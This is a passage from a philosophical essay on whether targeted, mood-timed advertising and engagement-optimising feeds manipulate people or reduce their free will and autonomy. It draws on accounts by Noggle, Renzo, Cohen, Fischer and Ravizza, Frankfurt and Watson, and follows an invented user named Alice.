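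He later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In Massimo Renzo's 2025 version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. The victim may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo stresses that the manipulator exploits the victim's ability to reason instead of bypassing it.

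This account best explains the candidate and the doctor, but it fits the cinema less well. If the flashed words make people buy a drink without any reasoning, the cinema does not seem to exploit any exercise of reason. Perhaps the message makes people thirsty, and they then treat their thirst as a reason to buy a drink. Renzo's definition would cover that case, but it would be surprising if the cinema counted as manipulative only because its message was not powerful enough to work without reasoning.

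Another difficulty is deciding which reasons matter. Alice had a reason to study French, because she had decided to. She also had reasons to see more of Brandon, and perhaps to stop brooding at home. If the relevant reasons are the ones she recognised when she was calm, the advertisement may have led her away from them. But a concert with a friend might have been right for her if the relevant reasons depend on what was good for her. Renzo could still say that she did the right thing for the wrong reason, because she acted out of envy of some photographs. According to the encyclopedia, the approach is hard to assess until its defenders say which kind of reason they mean.

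### Giving up on a definition

After so many counterexamples, Cohen's 2025 book gives up on finding conditions that all and only manipulative acts meet. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that an act counts to the extent that it resembles clear examples. What unites the examples is a metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor becomes more apt the more of these features an influence has:

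- The influencer intends to operate the person in this way.
- The influence works by getting into the person's head.
- It exploits their psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects they don't want.
- It departs from what people would expect in that situation.

Todd had suggested something similar in 2013, borrowing Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add an analogy from Sophie Grace Chappell: nobody can state exactly what makes something a mountain, but geologists still study mountains. Jongepier and Klenk also think, however, that if manipulative acts have no element in common, no single moral reason can count against all of them.

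Cohen accepts something close to this. He counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as putting an insecure guest at ease by means other than argument, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. This is far from ordinary usage, in which calling someone manipulative is nearly always a criticism. The dispute continues, and De Marco and Davies's *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* announced an issue for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen criticise each other's accounts, with replies from four other authors to follow in March 2027.

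Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, since these philosophers were mainly discussing other cases.

| | "Drink Coke" | Charity advertisement | Nagging app | Alice's advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes, if someone intends it |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes, unless meant to correct the audience's desires | Not if sincere | Usually not | Only if someone means to distort her feelings |
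| Mistake Account (Noggle, 2025) | Yes, if it makes a desire faulty | Not if the pity fits the facts | Yes, if the user gives in against their own judgment | Yes, if it works through a false impression or against her judgment |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo, 2025) | Unclear, if no reasoning takes place | No | Yes, if it is meant to make the user respond badly to reasons | Only if someone means her to respond badly to reasons |
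| Cluster concept (Cohen, 2025) | Close to a clear case | Far from one | In between | Fairly close, but short on intention |

The charity is the only example on which the accounts nearly agree. Alice's column is full of conditions. Learning more about Alice could in principle settle the ones about her state of mind, but not the ones about whether anybody meant to do this to her.

### What marketers know about the people they target

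In the same 2013 encyclopedia article, Todd suggested a reason why most advertising might not be manipulation. Suppose a man gets a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk, and falsely tells drivers heading to Pinsk that an accident has closed their road. When they learn the truth, they will say he duped them, but probably not that he manipulated them. Todd suspects this is because the trick requires no special knowledge of the drivers, only the general knowledge that people trust directions from strangers. He thinks the same may be true of marketing, because marketers usually aim at broad groups and can exploit only general facts about human psychology. Advertising might then be morally dubious without being sophisticated enough to count as manipulation.

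Susser and colleagues distinguish biases that affect nearly everyone, such as sensitivity to how a choice is framed, from vulnerabilities specific to one person, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. Digital records can now reveal these individual vulnerabilities to marketers. Susser and colleagues imagine a bank that advertises high-interest loans to people whose data suggest that they are desperate. They also point out that a website, unlike a roadside billboard, can change for each visitor and adjust based on the visitor's response.

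Even so, Iago knows Othello as an individual, while Sharely's prediction about Alice uses her data but is still a generalisation about a group, if a small and rapidly changing one. This difference seems a weak defence of Todd's remark. A con artist who has learned from fifty earlier victims how lonely widowers behave is also applying a generalisation, and most people would say that he manipulates a new widower when he spots the signs and picks his moment.

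Special knowledge may be the wrong test for manipulation. The cinema has no information about the individuals in its audience, and Gorin's doctor exploits a bias that most patients share. Detailed knowledge also doesn't make an influence manipulative, since a friend might use it to choose a novel you will love. It makes more sense to treat such knowledge as something that can make manipulation worse or easier to carry out. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, list personalisation and opacity among the "aggravating factors" of online manipulation.

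Todd's other explanation for why wearing cologne seems innocent holds up better. People who agree to a date know that the other person will try to look and smell attractive. Anyone swayed by these tactics can't complain, because they should have expected them and taken precautions. Advertising has familiar rules too. Alice knows that ticket sellers make concerts look exciting and can allow for that, but she can't allow for an advertisement timed to appear when she feels left out, because she hasn't been told that advertisers do this. Todd's conclusion therefore still seems right for billboards, and probably for bath bomb advertisements shown to people who have been looking at bath products. It's much less plausible for advertisements timed by signs of mood that people don't know they are giving.

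### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Jongepier and Klenk use an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend, but adds that they hadn't meant to and didn't realise they were doing it. The apology sounds strange because manipulation seems to be something people do on purpose.

In its general form, the requirement is that manipulators must be able to form intentions and must act on one. A more specific form, in Noggle's 1996 paper, is that they must intend the victim to fall short of some ideal. Kate Manne thinks this is too demanding. She describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

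Nobody involved in Alice's evening meets the specific requirement. The ticket seller and Telos wanted sales and clicks, but nobody decided to catch her at a low moment, and probably nobody knew she was having one. If manipulation requires such a decision, then Alice wasn't manipulated, even though a salesman who did the same thing deliberately would have manipulated her.

Baron's own standard is easier to meet. She thinks it can be enough to aim to get people to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. This describes Telos fairly well, and it has the advantage of attributing the manipulation to people who can answer for it. The standard works best when the company has some idea of the risk. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt move further from individual intentions, describing manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent phenomenon,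 more like collective action than anything a single person intends.

In their chapter "Manipulative Machines", Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson try to explain manipulation without appealing to intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) sets out their argument in plain language. An imaginary engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, and others are horrified but can't look away. The engineer didn't expect this. The algorithm seems to manipulate at least the horrified viewers, and if it does, the manipulation can't consist in the engineer's intentions.

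But dropping the requirement doesn't work either. Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

The proposed solution has two conditions. The behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency must partly explain why the behaviour exists. The stranger's face fails the second condition, since its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. The algorithm meets that condition because it recommends insurrection videos partly for their tendency to keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to.

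The second condition distinguishes two versions of Alice's evening. In one, Brandon happens to invite her while she is feeling low, and the effect of her mood on her answer doesn't explain why he wrote. In the other, an advertisement appears then because people like her tended to click at such times. No one needs to have understood the pattern, since training kept whatever led to clicks.

The first condition is more problematic. Gorin's cases suggest that manipulation doesn't have to bypass reason, and it isn't clear that the advertisement bypassed Alice's reason. The explanation also has to be of the right kind. A baby's cry presumably sounds the way it does because it makes adults act before they stop to think, but it seems wrong to call newborns manipulative. Perhaps a defender of the account would accept the cry as harmless manipulation. Otherwise, the account needs another condition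 to exclude it.

Training for clicks also doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of getting them. Suppose the concert advertisement worked because party photos reminded people that they had meant to see more of their friends. The network would have learned the same pattern and shown the same advertisement. This indifference is central to the philosopher Michael Klenk's account in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He argues that manipulators choose their method because it is effective and not because it reveals reasons to the other person. He compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants to convey something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true.

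This account fits ranking systems better than any that requires a plan, but it may count too much as manipulation. A charity that tests two photographs and keeps the one that raises more money has also chosen its method for its effect. If the charity cares about nothing else, its truthful advertisement becomes manipulative, and so does almost any advertisement picked by counting clicks. Klenk could reply that the charity may also care about not misleading people, and would reject a profitable photograph that did. That test is useful for companies too. The penalties in the formula that ranked Alice's feed suggest that its designers took some care, but none of the penalties applied to exploiting loneliness.

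Klenk also separates manipulative behaviour, which concerns what the influencer does, from manipulated behaviour, which concerns what happens to the person influenced. He argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had come to suspect his wife because of a bad dream, nobody would have manipulated him. If a robot had played Iago's part, Othello's complaint would be the same as it is against the human Iago. On this view, people can be manipulated by technology whether or not it intends anything. But to say that Alice's purchase was manipulated, we would first have to show that the timing of the advertisement wronged her. Meta's subscription raised the same problem, because the answer there depended on what users were entitled to.

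According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Nyholm more cautiously describes technology as exerting "manipulation-like" influences. With this term, we can reserve "manipulation" for beings that can intend to manipulate, and still acknowledge that software can do something similar. The term also fits the oddness of Baron's apology. But people may take "manipulation-like" to mean less serious, which the argument about intention doesn't support.

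One could also look for a sense in which software has intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues define the intention behind an AI agent's act in terms of the agent's reasons for choosing it. They acknowledge that ascribing intent to AI systems is contentious and that no theory of intent is generally accepted. If such a definition succeeded, it might apply more readily to a chatbot instructed to persuade someone than to a system that only ranks posts.

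Graff's example gives a reason to drop the requirement of intention, at least when the question is about Alice. He asks whether her decision was really her own, and her position would be the same whether a network or a marketing executive had discovered the pattern. The executive's intention would matter a great deal if she wanted to know whom to blame, but less if she wanted to know how much of her evening she had decided for herself.

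For the same reason, calling an influence manipulative doesn't by itself show that the person influenced is unfree. The word often describes what the manipulator does or fails to care about, while free will concerns the other person's control over the choice. Jacques followed the arguments, drew the conclusion that his own beliefs supported and acted on it, but if Gorin is right, James still manipulated him.

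## Whether a targeted choice still responds to reasons

Jacques would presumably have gone on living if his cousin's arguments against God had been bad. Many compatibilists think free will consists largely of this sensitivity to reasons.

### Fischer and Ravizza's account

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential version of this idea in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. In one of their examples, a learner driver steers right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor would have turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else, but he never had to touch the wheel. She steered the car herself, even though it could only have gone right.

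She had what Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, calls guidance control, but she lacked regulative control, the ability to choose and do otherwise. Fischer argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control, so people could be responsible in a deterministic world even if nobody in it could ever do otherwise.

People have guidance control of an act when it comes from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that led to the act, such as deliberation, habit or panic. It is their own only if they have taken responsibility for acting in that way, a condition that matters mainly in cases of global manipulation. To test whether the mechanism responds to reasons, we hold it fixed, imagine that the reasons had been different, and work out what the person would have done.

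This may look like the ability to do otherwise under another name. Fischer replies that the imagined situations only help to describe the process that actually operated. Similarly, a sugar lump in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never gets wet.

A person can be responsible for a choice even if the process that produced it doesn't respond to every sufficient reason to do something else. If responsibility required people to notice and act on every such reason, anyone who knowingly watched television when they should have been working would escape blame, because they didn't act on the reason they saw.

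A weak requirement is that the person would have acted differently for at least one possible reason. Fischer and Ravizza used this as a first approximation in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (book chapter, online edition 2012). But a man might attack strangers and stop only if one of them were wearing a green hat, which he considers an excellent reason to stop. He would meet this requirement, though he seems deranged.

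Their solution was to split responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on those reasons. Moderate responsiveness requires regular receptivity, meaning that the reasons a person would recognise must form an understandable pattern, fit reality and include some moral reasons. If Alice would see a price of $300 as a reason to stay at home, she should see $600 as one too. The man with the green hat exception lacks regular receptivity.

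Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same process leads the person to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and to act on it. Fischer and Ravizza ask for less here because we blame people who see what they ought to do and don't do it. They also argue that a process that can react to one such reason can react to any of them, even if it often doesn't.

Alfred Mele rejects this last step, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) takes up his objection that weak reactivity is inadequate. Mele's example is a man with agoraphobia so severe that he wouldn't leave his house for his daughter's wedding next door, but would if the house were on fire. He recognises reasons perfectly well and would react to one of them, but it seems wrong to blame him for missing the wedding. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* likewise argues that responsibility requires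 much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza require. Because their standard is so easy to meet, it would be more reassuring if Alice could meet a harder one.

### Varying Alice's reasons

Suppose Alice's two tickets cost $80 in total. We can keep everything about how she decided the same, including the party photos and her low mood, and change one fact at a time.

| What changes | Would she see a reason not to buy? | What would she probably do? |
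|---|---|---|
| The tickets cost $800 | Yes | Close the page |
| She has an exam the morning after the concert | Yes | Hesitate, and perhaps buy them anyway |
| A close friend is seriously ill and needs her that evening | Yes, including a moral reason | Stay with the friend |

These answers are guesses about a fictional person, but nothing in Graff's story suggests that she would buy the tickets in every row. If she wouldn't, she has guidance control. She would probably meet a stricter standard too, since reasons weaker than a house fire would change her mind.

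Neglecting her French doesn't change this result. If she remembered her plan to study and bought the tickets anyway, she was weak-willed in a familiar way. If she forgot the plan for an evening, she was still able to recognise it as a reason, since she could have seen the point had Brandon written back, "Aren't you supposed to be studying?"

Click rates also suggest that such advertisements are not irresistible. In the invented example of the ticket seller's auction, good timing tripled the click rate, but 97 of every 100 people who saw the advertisement at the ideal moment still did not click. A low average does not, however, rule out that a few people couldn't resist.

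### Choosing the description

Alice passes if her way of deciding was ordinary deliberation, slightly hurried and coloured by her mood. A critic could describe it more narrowly as "clicking while feeling left out". If we hold that process fixed, Alice clicks whatever the tickets cost, because the description includes the click. But if the description can include the act, nobody has ever acted freely. Someone who donates a kidney after months of thought also fails if the process is "donating a kidney after months of thought".

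The description therefore has to leave out the act. "Responding to an advertisement while feeling left out" does so and is harder to dismiss. It specifies her mood but not how she responds, so the result depends on how much prices, exams and sick friends matter to someone in that mood.

A defender of the advertisement might leave the mood out as well and treat it as one more thing Alice took into account. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for choosing between such descriptions and rely on intuitions about clear cases. One clear case is Frankfurt's example of a person with a pathological terror of bees. If we left the terror out of the process, this person would look responsive to reasons, since people who aren't terrified weigh the risk of a sting sensibly. The terror has to count as part of the process because it changes how the person handles every other reason.

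That suggests that a mood or similar state belongs in the description to the extent that it changes how much other reasons count, but not if it only adds a reason of its own. Being mildly hungry gives someone a reason to eat, while starvation can make them disregard nearly every other reason. Alice's dissatisfaction seems closer to mild hunger, but that depends on her psychology, and the answer could be different for someone more unhappy.

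The narrow description may suit her click, which took a fraction of a second. She may hardly have thought about it. The description may suit scrolling even better, because the next post appears before anyone has decided to see it. But it doesn't suit the purchase, because before she paid she had found a band she liked, written to Brandon and waited for his reply.

Luguri and Strahilevitz came close to running this test on real people when they tripled the price of their data protection plan, which made little difference to how many people signed up when faced with dark patterns. Many of those who signed up might still have refused at ten times the price or for some other reason, so the result doesn't show that they lacked guidance control. But Alice could weigh the price more easily than they could, because the seller showed it clearly and left her time to think.

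### Arguments that manipulated people remain free

Suppose that the advertisement did manipulate Alice. Several philosophers would say that this leaves her freedom, or at least her autonomy, intact.

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with the value of autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her argument, manipulation doesn't take away people's ability to choose and typically relies on their using it. The ticket seller, unlike a pickpocket, needed Alice to want to go out, pick a concert and pay for it.

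This is right about what manipulation relies on, but the conclusion needs more support. Robbers and con artists also rely on their victims' choices, and we can't tell how good the conditions for a choice were just from the fact that someone made it. The encyclopedia suggests a similar reply, that false beliefs may leave someone's values and powers of reasoning untouched yet still make them worse at achieving their chosen ends, which is plausibly a loss of some kind of autonomy.

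Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation. She argues that manipulation is everywhere in human life and is often harmless or even valuable, as in romance, where people cultivate love partly by managing what the other person sees and feels. Defenders of autonomy can answer that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would welcome aren't the wrongful ones. The analogy with romance also fits advertising badly, since people on a date expect to be charmed, and someone who enjoys that might still object to the same treatment from a mortgage broker.

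Todd Long, whose similar 2014 argument the encyclopedia cites, has written about people who act on manipulated information. His earlier paper, *Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness, Moral Responsibility, and Manipulation*, examined Fischer and Ravizza's account. Because that account refers to mechanisms, it is natural to distinguish tampering with how someone decides from tampering with the information they use. The drivers who took the road to Minsk because a stranger told them theirs was closed had received a false report, but their way of choosing a route still worked as well as ever and would have served them well with a true one. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, they had guidance control throughout.

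This distinction covers much deceptive advertising, which gives people bad information and relies on them to reason from it. It is less helpful in Alice's case, because her information about the concert was accurate and the party photos may have affected both what she believed about her friends and how much weight she gave that belief.

Whereas Buss and Long defend the manipulated person's choice, Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, object to inferring a loss of autonomy from manipulation. They mainly criticize Susser and colleagues, whom they read as arguing that online technologies influence people manipulatively and that manipulative influence undermines autonomy. Klenk and Hancock think this treats manipulation and lost autonomy as linked by definition, like being a bachelor and being unmarried. They compare the real relationship to the one between bottles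 and plastic. Most bottles may be plastic, but one has to check whether a particular bottle is.

Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an invented app called Breakthrough, which reminds people of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped those goals, and encourages people to revise them. Cordula, an avid user, stops seeing several old friends, whose friendship has come to seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She responds well to reasons and endorses her new life after reflection, so she is autonomous by the usual standards. Klenk and Hancock think she still seems manipulated, because the app has such an overpowering influence on her.

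The example isn't very persuasive. Breakthrough openly does what Cordula wanted, so under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires hidden influence, it doesn't manipulate her. Readers who feel uneasy about her may be reacting to how much of her life she has handed over, and may then doubt her autonomy as well.

Klenk and Hancock have a better argument that doesn't depend on Cordula. Whenever someone endorses what they are doing, we can ask where the endorsement came from, where its source came from, and so on. Manipulation could have entered at any step. If autonomy required every step to be free of manipulation, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

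This shows that manipulation and autonomy can coexist, though not that they usually do, and Klenk and Hancock accept that researchers should investigate how online technologies affect autonomy. They recommend studying the experiences that make people feel less autonomous. That would work for nagging apps, but people don't feel an influence they haven't noticed. For hidden targeting, a better method would be to change people's reasons and measure whether their choices change too.

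### The case that manipulation goes deeper

In *The Manipulationist Threat to moral responsibility*, Moody (2025) thinks ordinary manipulation is much more damaging. His example is Antonio, the relative who announces at family gatherings that vaccines cause autism or that the election was stolen. Moody cites psychological findings that people often fail to notice when they have received something other than what they chose (choice-blindness), tend to believe statements they have heard repeatedly (the truth effect), and favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias). He argues that these tendencies make people far easier to manipulate than they suppose, particularly through social media.

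According to Moody, such manipulation bypasses rational control and changes the beliefs, desires and preferences that people reason from. A theory that judges Antonio by how well his acts fit these attitudes will therefore miss the problem. Moody considers several compatibilist theories, including ones based on reasons-responsiveness, and concludes that they can't properly explain either why Antonio is still responsible or why he has an excuse. He proposes justifying blame by its effects instead, so blaming Antonio may be appropriate because of the good it does.

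Moody's findings show that beliefs can change for causes that aren't reasons, but it doesn't follow that Antonio can't respond to reasons. If he would vaccinate his daughter when a doctor he trusts explained the evidence, or when measles reached her school, his decision still responds to reasons, though slowly. But if he couldn't recognize any evidence as a reason, he would lack receptivity on this subject, and Fischer and Ravizza's account could excuse him.

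Repetition and confirmation bias also influence people who have never met a manipulator, including those who believe true things because everyone around them repeats them. If these tendencies removed rational control, people would lack it over most of their beliefs. Moody might accept this, since his own theory of blame doesn't depend on such control, but targeted persuasion would then no longer be a special threat to rational control.

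### What the person doesn't know

Someone can be in full control of an act and still be blameless because they didn't know what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the usual view that responsibility requires both control and appropriate knowledge. Suppose one of the drivers on the road to Minsk was going to see her dying father, and the detour made her arrive too late. She took the detour freely and for what seemed an excellent reason. Nobody would blame her, because she had no way of knowing that the other road was open.

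Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to be morally responsible for an act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a strict view, on which people must be aware that their conduct is wrong, all things considered. On weaker views, it is enough to believe that the act has the features that make it wrong, or to be capable of becoming aware of them.

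Alice knew the price, the date and the band, but not why the advertisement had appeared at that moment. Suppose that she had promised to spend the evening of the concert with a sick friend. She would have known that she was breaking a promise, so she would meet even the stricter demands. It would be odd for her to excuse herself to the friend by saying she hadn't realised that the advertisement was timed to her mood. People seldom know everything that made them want something, and we don't usually excuse them on that ground.

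Deceptive advertising is different because it affects what a person knows. If a man gives his mother a herbal remedy because an advertisement falsely claimed that it was safe with her heart medicine, he may well be blameless when she falls ill. Whether the advertisement also reduced his free will depends on whether knowledge is part of control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers, including Fischer and Ravizza, keep the two separate, which implies that the man had free will and an excuse. Others treat knowledge as part of control, so on their view the lie took away some of his control and thereby reduced his free will.

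Some critics think that keeping the control and knowledge conditions separate leaves a gap in Fischer and Ravizza's account of control. A person might be good at recognising reasons in general but unable to recognise the one that counts against a particular act. On their account, this person would have guidance control, although blame would seem unfair. In many cases Fischer and Ravizza can use the knowledge condition to explain why, but they must then concede that guidance control is not enough for blame.

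*Socializing Responsibility* adds that institutions can be responsible when individuals fail to meet the knowledge condition, because people rely on their society for signs of whom to trust. A platform that displayed false medical claims in the same format as hospital notices might share the blame for what the man gave his mother, even if it never tried to deceive him.

### Graff's two conditions

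Graff could accept nearly all of this about responsibility and still object to what happened to Alice. He is concerned with autonomy, which he thinks requires more of a person than responsibility does on Fischer and Ravizza's account.

Graff's first condition is the capacity to act on considerations that really are reasons. Someone with a toothache who visits a dentist acts for a reason. But if the dentist bribed her way through dental school and can't relieve pain, the patient is mistaken about having a good reason to see her. He thinks such mistakes reduce autonomy if they are frequent enough, because people who keep acting on false reasons aren't living by their own values.

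The other condition is coherence with one's own projects. Alice can often find good reasons for several ways of spending an evening, and her decision to learn French makes one of them matter more to her. She remains free to drop the project, but Graff thinks an autonomous person either follows through or knowingly gives it up. She may also have many projects, and they may change. A pattern of evenings unrelated to any of them reduces her autonomy.

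Influence can undermine each condition by weakening the relevant ability or by making the ability hard to use, which gives Graff four ways of undermining autonomy:

| | Acting for real reasons | Keeping to one's own projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakening the ability** | Eroding the capacity to deliberate or to tell truth from falsehood | Eroding the self-esteem needed to stand by a plan |
| **Making it hard to use** | Spreading falsehoods or framing choices misleadingly | Tempting people through passing moods |

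Alice's advertisement is mainly an example of temptation through a passing mood. Graff points out that an influencer can induce such a mood or exploit an existing one, and thinks both can be a problem. He illustrates this by extending Noggle's example of the vivid appeal for starving children. Suppose the listener has thought for a long time about where to give his limited money and has chosen wildlife conservation. An acquaintance who knows this and still describes the children's suffering gives him a real reason to donate to them, but also makes it harder to stick to his decision.

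Sharely's software has no information about Alice's French. Graff answers that Telos can predict the general effect without knowing anyone's plans. A considerate friend plays on someone's feelings only when the cause seems important, whereas a system trained on clicks does so whenever that gets clicks. It can also detect moods from signs a friend would miss. The reasons it brings forward would match what people had decided to do with their time only by luck.

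Even honesty wouldn't entirely solve this. Graff imagines Sharely telling Alice that her activity suggests an interest in more active evenings. If Alice thinks about it and agrees, she is clearly responding to a reason, but she may still not learn French.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the entries in Graff's table would affect guidance control differently. Severe damage to the ability to recognise reasons would remove that control. Falsehoods and temptation usually leave the ability in place, though falsehoods may provide an excuse and temptation rarely does. So temptation, the kind of influence that best describes Alice's evening, threatens her free will least.

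The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence that temptation occurs. Graff cites research linking heavy social media use to poorer attention and memory, and to lower self-esteem. But he acknowledges that the findings on self-esteem are inconclusive, perhaps because people differ so much, and he uses his examples to illustrate the risks rather than to prove that the harms happen.

### Whether creating a risk is enough

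Graff thinks Telos could be in the wrong even without such proof. He holds that an influence is wrongful if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. Exposing workers to asbestos wrongs even those who never get cancer, and a housing company that neglects a building until it collapses on its tenants can't excuse itself by saying it meant no harm.

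The comparison with asbestos removes the need to prove what Telos intended or that Sharely changed any particular decision, but it still requires evidence about users as a group. We condemn exposure to asbestos because studies have shown that exposed people get cancer more often. Graff accepts that his analogy works only if people are generally better placed to exercise autonomy away from social media than on it. He finds this plausible given how the algorithms learn, but that is weaker evidence than the studies on asbestos.

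Taken literally, Graff's condition is also too broad. A publisher who releases a gripping series of detective novels can predict that some readers will neglect their French, and could decline to publish. The band could likewise have played on a night when fewer people had plans. These are risks to coherence, yet it seems odd to say that the publisher or the band has done anything that needs outweighing. Elsewhere Graff writes of significant and undue risks, and of a high probability of leaving people substantially less autonomous. Those qualifications improve the view, but most of its verdicts then depend on them. To apply them, we would need to know how large the risk is, what users get in return, whether they understood it and how easily the company could reduce it.

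Creating a risk to autonomy can therefore be wrong, much as driving too fast past a school is wrong even when no child steps into the road. The strongest evidence that Telos acted wrongly would be that it knew its feed was overriding people's plans and had a cheap alternative. But a finding against Telos wouldn't settle whether Alice chose freely, because Telos could have wrongly put her autonomy at risk without impairing it.

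### What failing the test would take

If the cinema's flashed "Drink Coke" messages worked, whether they took away the audience's control would depend on how far the effect went. If the messages only made people want a Coke, they would still have to walk to the counter, and most would turn back on finding that it cost $50. Their desire would have a strange origin, but the way they acted on it would respond to reasons. To bypass their reasoning completely, the messages would have to make them buy the Coke whatever they found at the counter. Popular accounts of hypnosis describe something like this, but no ordinary advertisement comes close.

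Compulsion is a more realistic danger. Suppose a man with a gambling addiction sees a betting advertisement minutes after a loss. If he would place the next bet whatever the consequences, he lacks even weak reactivity. But many addicts would stop if their children walked in. On Fischer and Ravizza's standard, they then have guidance control. That verdict seems as harsh as blaming Mele's agoraphobic for missing the wedding, and on a stricter standard such a man may lack guidance control. Targeting could reach unfree choices without making anyone less free. The advertisement wouldn't have caused the man's addiction, but a system trained to find people who will place a bet would tend to pick him out, because people who respond poorly to reasons for stopping are reliable customers.

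Lasting damage to the capacity itself would be worse, because it would affect choices, though not necessarily all of them, made long after the person had put the phone away. A teenager might come to see no weight as low enough, partly because of what her feed has shown her, until she no longer sees hunger and a doctor's warnings as reasons to eat. She could still judge sensibly about schoolwork and friends. Her regular receptivity to reasons would have failed in one part of her life, and a test of only her general ability to reason would not detect the failure.

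## Whether a desire produced by advertising is the person's own

Alice could weigh the price of the tickets, and she would have changed her mind if a friend had fallen ill. She might still complain afterwards that she never really wanted to go. In one sense she did, but people disown some of their desires, and many compatibilists think a free choice has to come from a desire the person doesn't disown. Critics of advertising made a related complaint long before anyone could time an advertisement to a mood. They said companies sell products by first making people want them.

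### Frankfurt's addicts and Watson's values

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares people who have the same irresistible addiction but different attitudes to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but always ends up taking the drug. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order desire to act on the wish to refrain. Because he sides with that wish, he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will, even though it is his own. A willing addict has the same craving but is delighted with it, and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton" addict, who may plan cleverly how to get the drug but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

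Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, although he would have taken it whatever he wanted. The unwilling addict takes it against his will. On this account, responsibility depends on whether people act on the desire they want to act on. (Frankfurt keeps the phrase "freedom of the will" for something more demanding, the freedom to have a different will, which even the willing addict lacks.)

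The second-order desire has to concern what one does, not only what one feels. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to take it. Window-shoppers may be similar, since they can enjoy being tempted without wanting to buy anything.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objects that a second-order desire is only another desire. It adds one more competitor to a conflict, and a person might not care whether that one wins either. Frankfurt had anticipated this and answered that someone can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson calls this answer arbitrary because it rules out the next question without answering it. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Frankfurt later also required people to be satisfied with the higher-order desire.

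Watson looks instead to what people value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. People act freely when their values move them, but their own desires can make them unfree by preventing them from doing what they value most. The unwilling addict is unfree because his craving moves him to act regardless of what he thinks best.

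Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts can disagree about shoppers. Suppose a man likes the idea of being moved by a passion for expensive watches, because the men in the advertisements seem to be, and he buys one. If asked in a calm moment, he would say that expensive watches are a waste of money. He passes Frankfurt's test because he acted on a desire he wanted to act on, but he went against his values. That alone doesn't make him unfree on Watson's account, because he may have been able to resist. Watson admits that the distinction between wanting and valuing does not separate compulsion from ordinary weakness of will.

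Watson also describes desires that affect people's judgement only while they last, so that a thing seems worth doing during the desire but not before or after it. Alice's desire may have been similar. Hunger is different, because people think eating is worthwhile even when they aren't hungry. If Alice, in good spirits on a Sunday morning, still thinks that a concert is a good cure for feeling left out, her purchase reflected her values. If she can't understand why she made the purchase, it probably didn't reflect them. The desire more easily counts as her own under Frankfurt's test, because she seems to have been content with it when she acted on it.

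### Wants that production creates

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the idea that a rich country should keep producing more because people want more. He argued that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, partly through advertising and partly because people want what their neighbours have. He called this the dependence effect. Hunger arises without advertising, but in Galbraith's view, satisfying a want is a poor reason to run a factory if the want would not exist without that factory.

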